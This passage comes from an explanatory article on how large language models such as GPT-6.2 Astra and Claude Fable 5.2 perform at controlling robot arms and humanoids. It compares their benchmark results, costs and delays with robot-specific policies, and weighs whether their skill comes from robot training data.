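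The pattern reversed on unfamiliar household jobs. π0.5 completed one of 25 attempts, Astra alone completed 14, and Astra combined with π0.5 completed nine. The drop from 14 to nine could be chance, but the gap between one and 14 is too large to be chance. In these tests, the robot data helped mostly with tasks like those in the recordings, and the general-purpose model was much better at working out what to do in a new situation.

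Robot-specific training mattered most for hands with fingers. On ten simulated tasks, π0.5 scored 44 out of 100, Astra scored 17 and the two together scored 62. Galbot's engineers also had Astra turn a cylinder that the hand was already holding. A policy trained for this by reinforcement learning kept the cylinder close to its target angle 77% of the time, compared with 0.5% for Astra. Astra could usually keep hold of the cylinder, but turning it requires some fingers to let go and move while the others support it.

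In *VICTR*, Macesanu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at New York University tried Astra on a physical robot with two arms, using the easiest and hardest tasks from their own test. It put a square on a peg in one of five attempts and never finished sorting a group of items into containers. Giving it ten demonstrations to consult changed neither result. Astra always picked out the right objects, and when the gripper knocked the peg out of position, it detected the change and reached further. But it was slow, chose poor angles for grasping and misjudged heights and distances. Macesanu and colleagues conclude that robot-specific policies keep their advantage in physical execution. Five attempts per task are far too few to measure that advantage, though the conclusion fits Galbot's results in simulation.

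*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness. On physical robots, Astra was reliable at simple picking and placing, but it succeeded only 40% of the time across all tasks. In simulated tasks that required the gripper to turn and move at once along a precise path, it succeeded 11.1% of the time. Astra could also use readings from a touch sensor to correct its movements. If that ability proves robust, robots may be able to use touch to some extent without being trained on a large dataset of touch readings first.

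Zhang and colleagues had also planned to run RoboDojo's official tests on physical robots. They stopped after Astra repeatedly made unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. Robots trained on demonstrations can make dangerous movements too, but a model that was never trained on a particular arm may be especially poor at predicting what the arm will hit.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2

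In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Playground ranks them first and second in its index of robot policies, ahead of every model designed for robots. The index works like a chess rating. If two policies have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the odds that the first will get the higher score on a given benchmark are

$$10^{(R_A - R_B)/400}$$

so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. GPT-6.2 Astra has 2,051 points, about 801 more than π0, the leading policy of October 2024. That gives odds of $10^{801/400}$, or about 100 to 1. The odds for Claude Fable 5.2 are about 50 to 1.

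Like RoboArena's ranking, these odds measure how often a policy beats another, not how often it succeeds at a task. The index is better for measuring the pace of change. The leading policy's odds of beating π0 doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September. In August, the best policy reached an 80% success rate on a quarter of the tasks in the five benchmarks that Playground has followed longest. By late November, the best policy did so on 43%. On precision tasks, where GPT-6 Astra had been weak, the leader's odds rose 21-fold.

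A month after trying language models on physical robot arms, Artificial Analysis tested them on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with three-fingered hands (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). Each model got five practice attempts at a task and could carry over only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes. Across the ten tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

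GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. The conveyor result is encouraging because GPT-6 Astra had usually failed when it had to pick up a moving object shown in an image from RoboDojo's conveyor. But the two tests differ greatly, and a model that can save a program from its practice attempts has a large advantage on a repeated task.

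Housework was much harder. In 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine. GPT-6 Astra scored 76 out of 100 at folding clothes on RoboDojo, well above the four leading robot policies, so cloth isn't always the obstacle. Five practice attempts may be too few to learn to load a machine with a humanoid's hands.

### Time and cost

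Playground gives the clearest figures for physical robots. On the hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC, a real-robot benchmark, the best language model succeeds about one time in ten. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in model usage fees.

Most of that time and money goes on failed attempts. If one attempt in ten succeeds, each attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $11.50. If the success rate rose to 90%, each completed task would take about a ninth of the time and money, even if the model ran no faster. Playground calculates that the success rate would reach 90% within a year if progress continued at the pace since September, but only about 25% at the slower two-year pace. Three months of rapid progress are a weak basis for a forecast a year ahead.

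One completed task currently costs about as much as an hour of teleoperation in China, and a person could do the task many times in that hour. Simulated attempts are also expensive. Wang and colleagues put the cost of one attempt with their best version at $12.53 or more, up from $4.94 before they added depth and the code for calculating positions.

A higher success rate won't solve the problem of delay. Galbot's engineers used Astra to plan the whole-body movement of a walking humanoid. Thirty seconds of walking required 250 calls to the model, averaging 39.86 seconds each, or about two and three-quarter hours in total. The simulator paused during each call. A planner trained for the job took about 0.08 seconds.

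Berman and colleagues consider an arm bolted to a table a much more plausible use for language models than a walking robot, because the arm won't fall over while waiting for the model's output. Delays can still cause problems, since food can burn and objects can roll in the meantime. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra is also too large to run on board a robot, which would need a smaller model in case its internet connection failed.

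A slow model could still produce useful training data. Williams expects roboticists to use Astra to generate demonstrations and simulated practice environments, and Macesanu and colleagues suggest using large models to train small, fast ones. If this works, the large model would replace some of the people now paid to steer robots, and robot policies would still learn from large collections of recordings.

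### What caused the jump

Whether Astra learned to control robots from robot data matters for the data claim. Vedder says it did. He describes Astra as the first publicly released model of its kind pretrained on both egocentric video and teleoperated recordings, and says this is why it can control robots without further training. Vedder works at Physical Intelligence and may have good information, but he cites Robocurve's test of what Astra can do, which isn't evidence of what data it was trained on.

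OpenAI's launch documents don't settle whether GPT-6 Astra was trained on robot data. The training section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the model learned from "diverse datasets" and then from reinforcement learning that taught it to reason, but it doesn't name robot recordings or rule them out. The launch post advertises computer use and 3D design. Simonian's job is only circumstantial evidence that the model was trained on robot data. It shows that OpenAI had people working on robots again, five years after it disbanded its robotics team, so the company could well have had such data.

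Astra could plausibly have become good at controlling robots without training on robot data. Williams links this skill to a jump in its spatial reasoning. Astra scored 95.9% on a test of computer-aided design, where OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 83.3%. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right item on a crowded screen, Astra scored 92.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.9%. Wang and colleagues point out that steering an arm in this way is much like using a computer, because in both cases the model looks at a picture, names a position, and checks what happened. Training a model to click in the right place might also make it better at telling a gripper where to go.

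Playground's data offer some support for this explanation, at least for models released before October. Across 21 language models, those with better scores on coding benchmarks usually had higher robot ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The correlation would probably be weaker if robot skill depended mainly on secret robot data. However, it isn't conclusive, because the companies with the best coding models might also have the most robot data.

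The November models' scores are harder to explain by general ability alone. Playground fitted a trend to the earlier language models and found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 382 points higher on the robot index than its coding scores predicted, which multiplies its odds by about nine. Claude Fable 5.2 was 190 points above the trend. Adjusting for general intelligence as well as coding made little difference. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon stayed close to the trend. It was much better at coding than an earlier Gemini 4 model but gained only 70 points on the robot index.

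Playground believes that laboratories have started tuning their models specifically for robots, but acknowledges that public results can't show what the extra factor is. Neither coding tests nor general intelligence tests measure spatial skill well, so better vision could produce the same pattern. GPT-6 Astra is one of the pre-October models used to establish the trend, so the analysis provides little information about the original jump in September.

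A laboratory could tune its model for robots without robot recordings by training it in simulation and rewarding it for finishing tasks, much as laboratories already reward models for writing programs that work. That would count as robot-specific training, but it would give little support to the claim that a lack of demonstrations is the main obstacle.

The tests show that GPT-6 Astra could do many manipulation tasks without demonstrations of them, and that other language models given the same controls could not. It is still unknown how much robot data, if any, OpenAI and Anthropic used.

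### Two ways to read the result

If Astra was trained on little or no robot data, then general training, mostly on material unrelated to robots, gave it the ability to do a new job from an instruction, which large robot datasets had not produced. Its record fits this account fairly well. It did best on tasks that depended on understanding what someone wanted, and worst on those involving tight holes, moving objects or fingers, which web pages and screenshots contain little information about. Even the weak claim, that demonstrations are the main thing robots still need besides web data, would then be doubtful for simple tasks. It would remain plausible for delicate tasks, where π0.5 and other specially trained policies did better.

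If this account is right, robot companies should stop recording people picking up cups and concentrate on contact and precision. They could leave choosing what to pick up to someone else's general-purpose model.

If Vedder is right, Astra resembles a very large vision-language-action model, and its success is evidence for robot data. This is plausible, because RT-1-X and Generalist AI's smallest models couldn't make full use of their data and larger models did better. Perhaps robot recordings contained more useful knowledge than policies with a few billion parameters could learn, and a far larger model could learn it. Robot companies would then have good reason to keep collecting varied data, but they might need to train much larger models on it.

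Astra's weakness at precise work is only ambiguous evidence against this possibility. Demonstrations should have taught it how to insert a tube, but it acts by naming one target every few seconds and waiting, which would keep it from using much of what teleoperated recordings contain about fast, continuous movement. Some of the weakness also disappeared once Wang and colleagues improved the software. Astra's successes are also ambiguous, because egocentric video could teach a model where people put things as well as how they move.

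One way to distinguish the two accounts would be to train the same large model twice, once with robot recordings and human video and once without, and test both versions with the same controls. O'Neill and colleagues ran the reverse test on a smaller scale. They trained a version of RT-2-X without the web data, and it failed at skills from another robot's data. Only the companies that train the largest models could afford to train a model like Astra twice, and they would have to disclose what robot data they hold.
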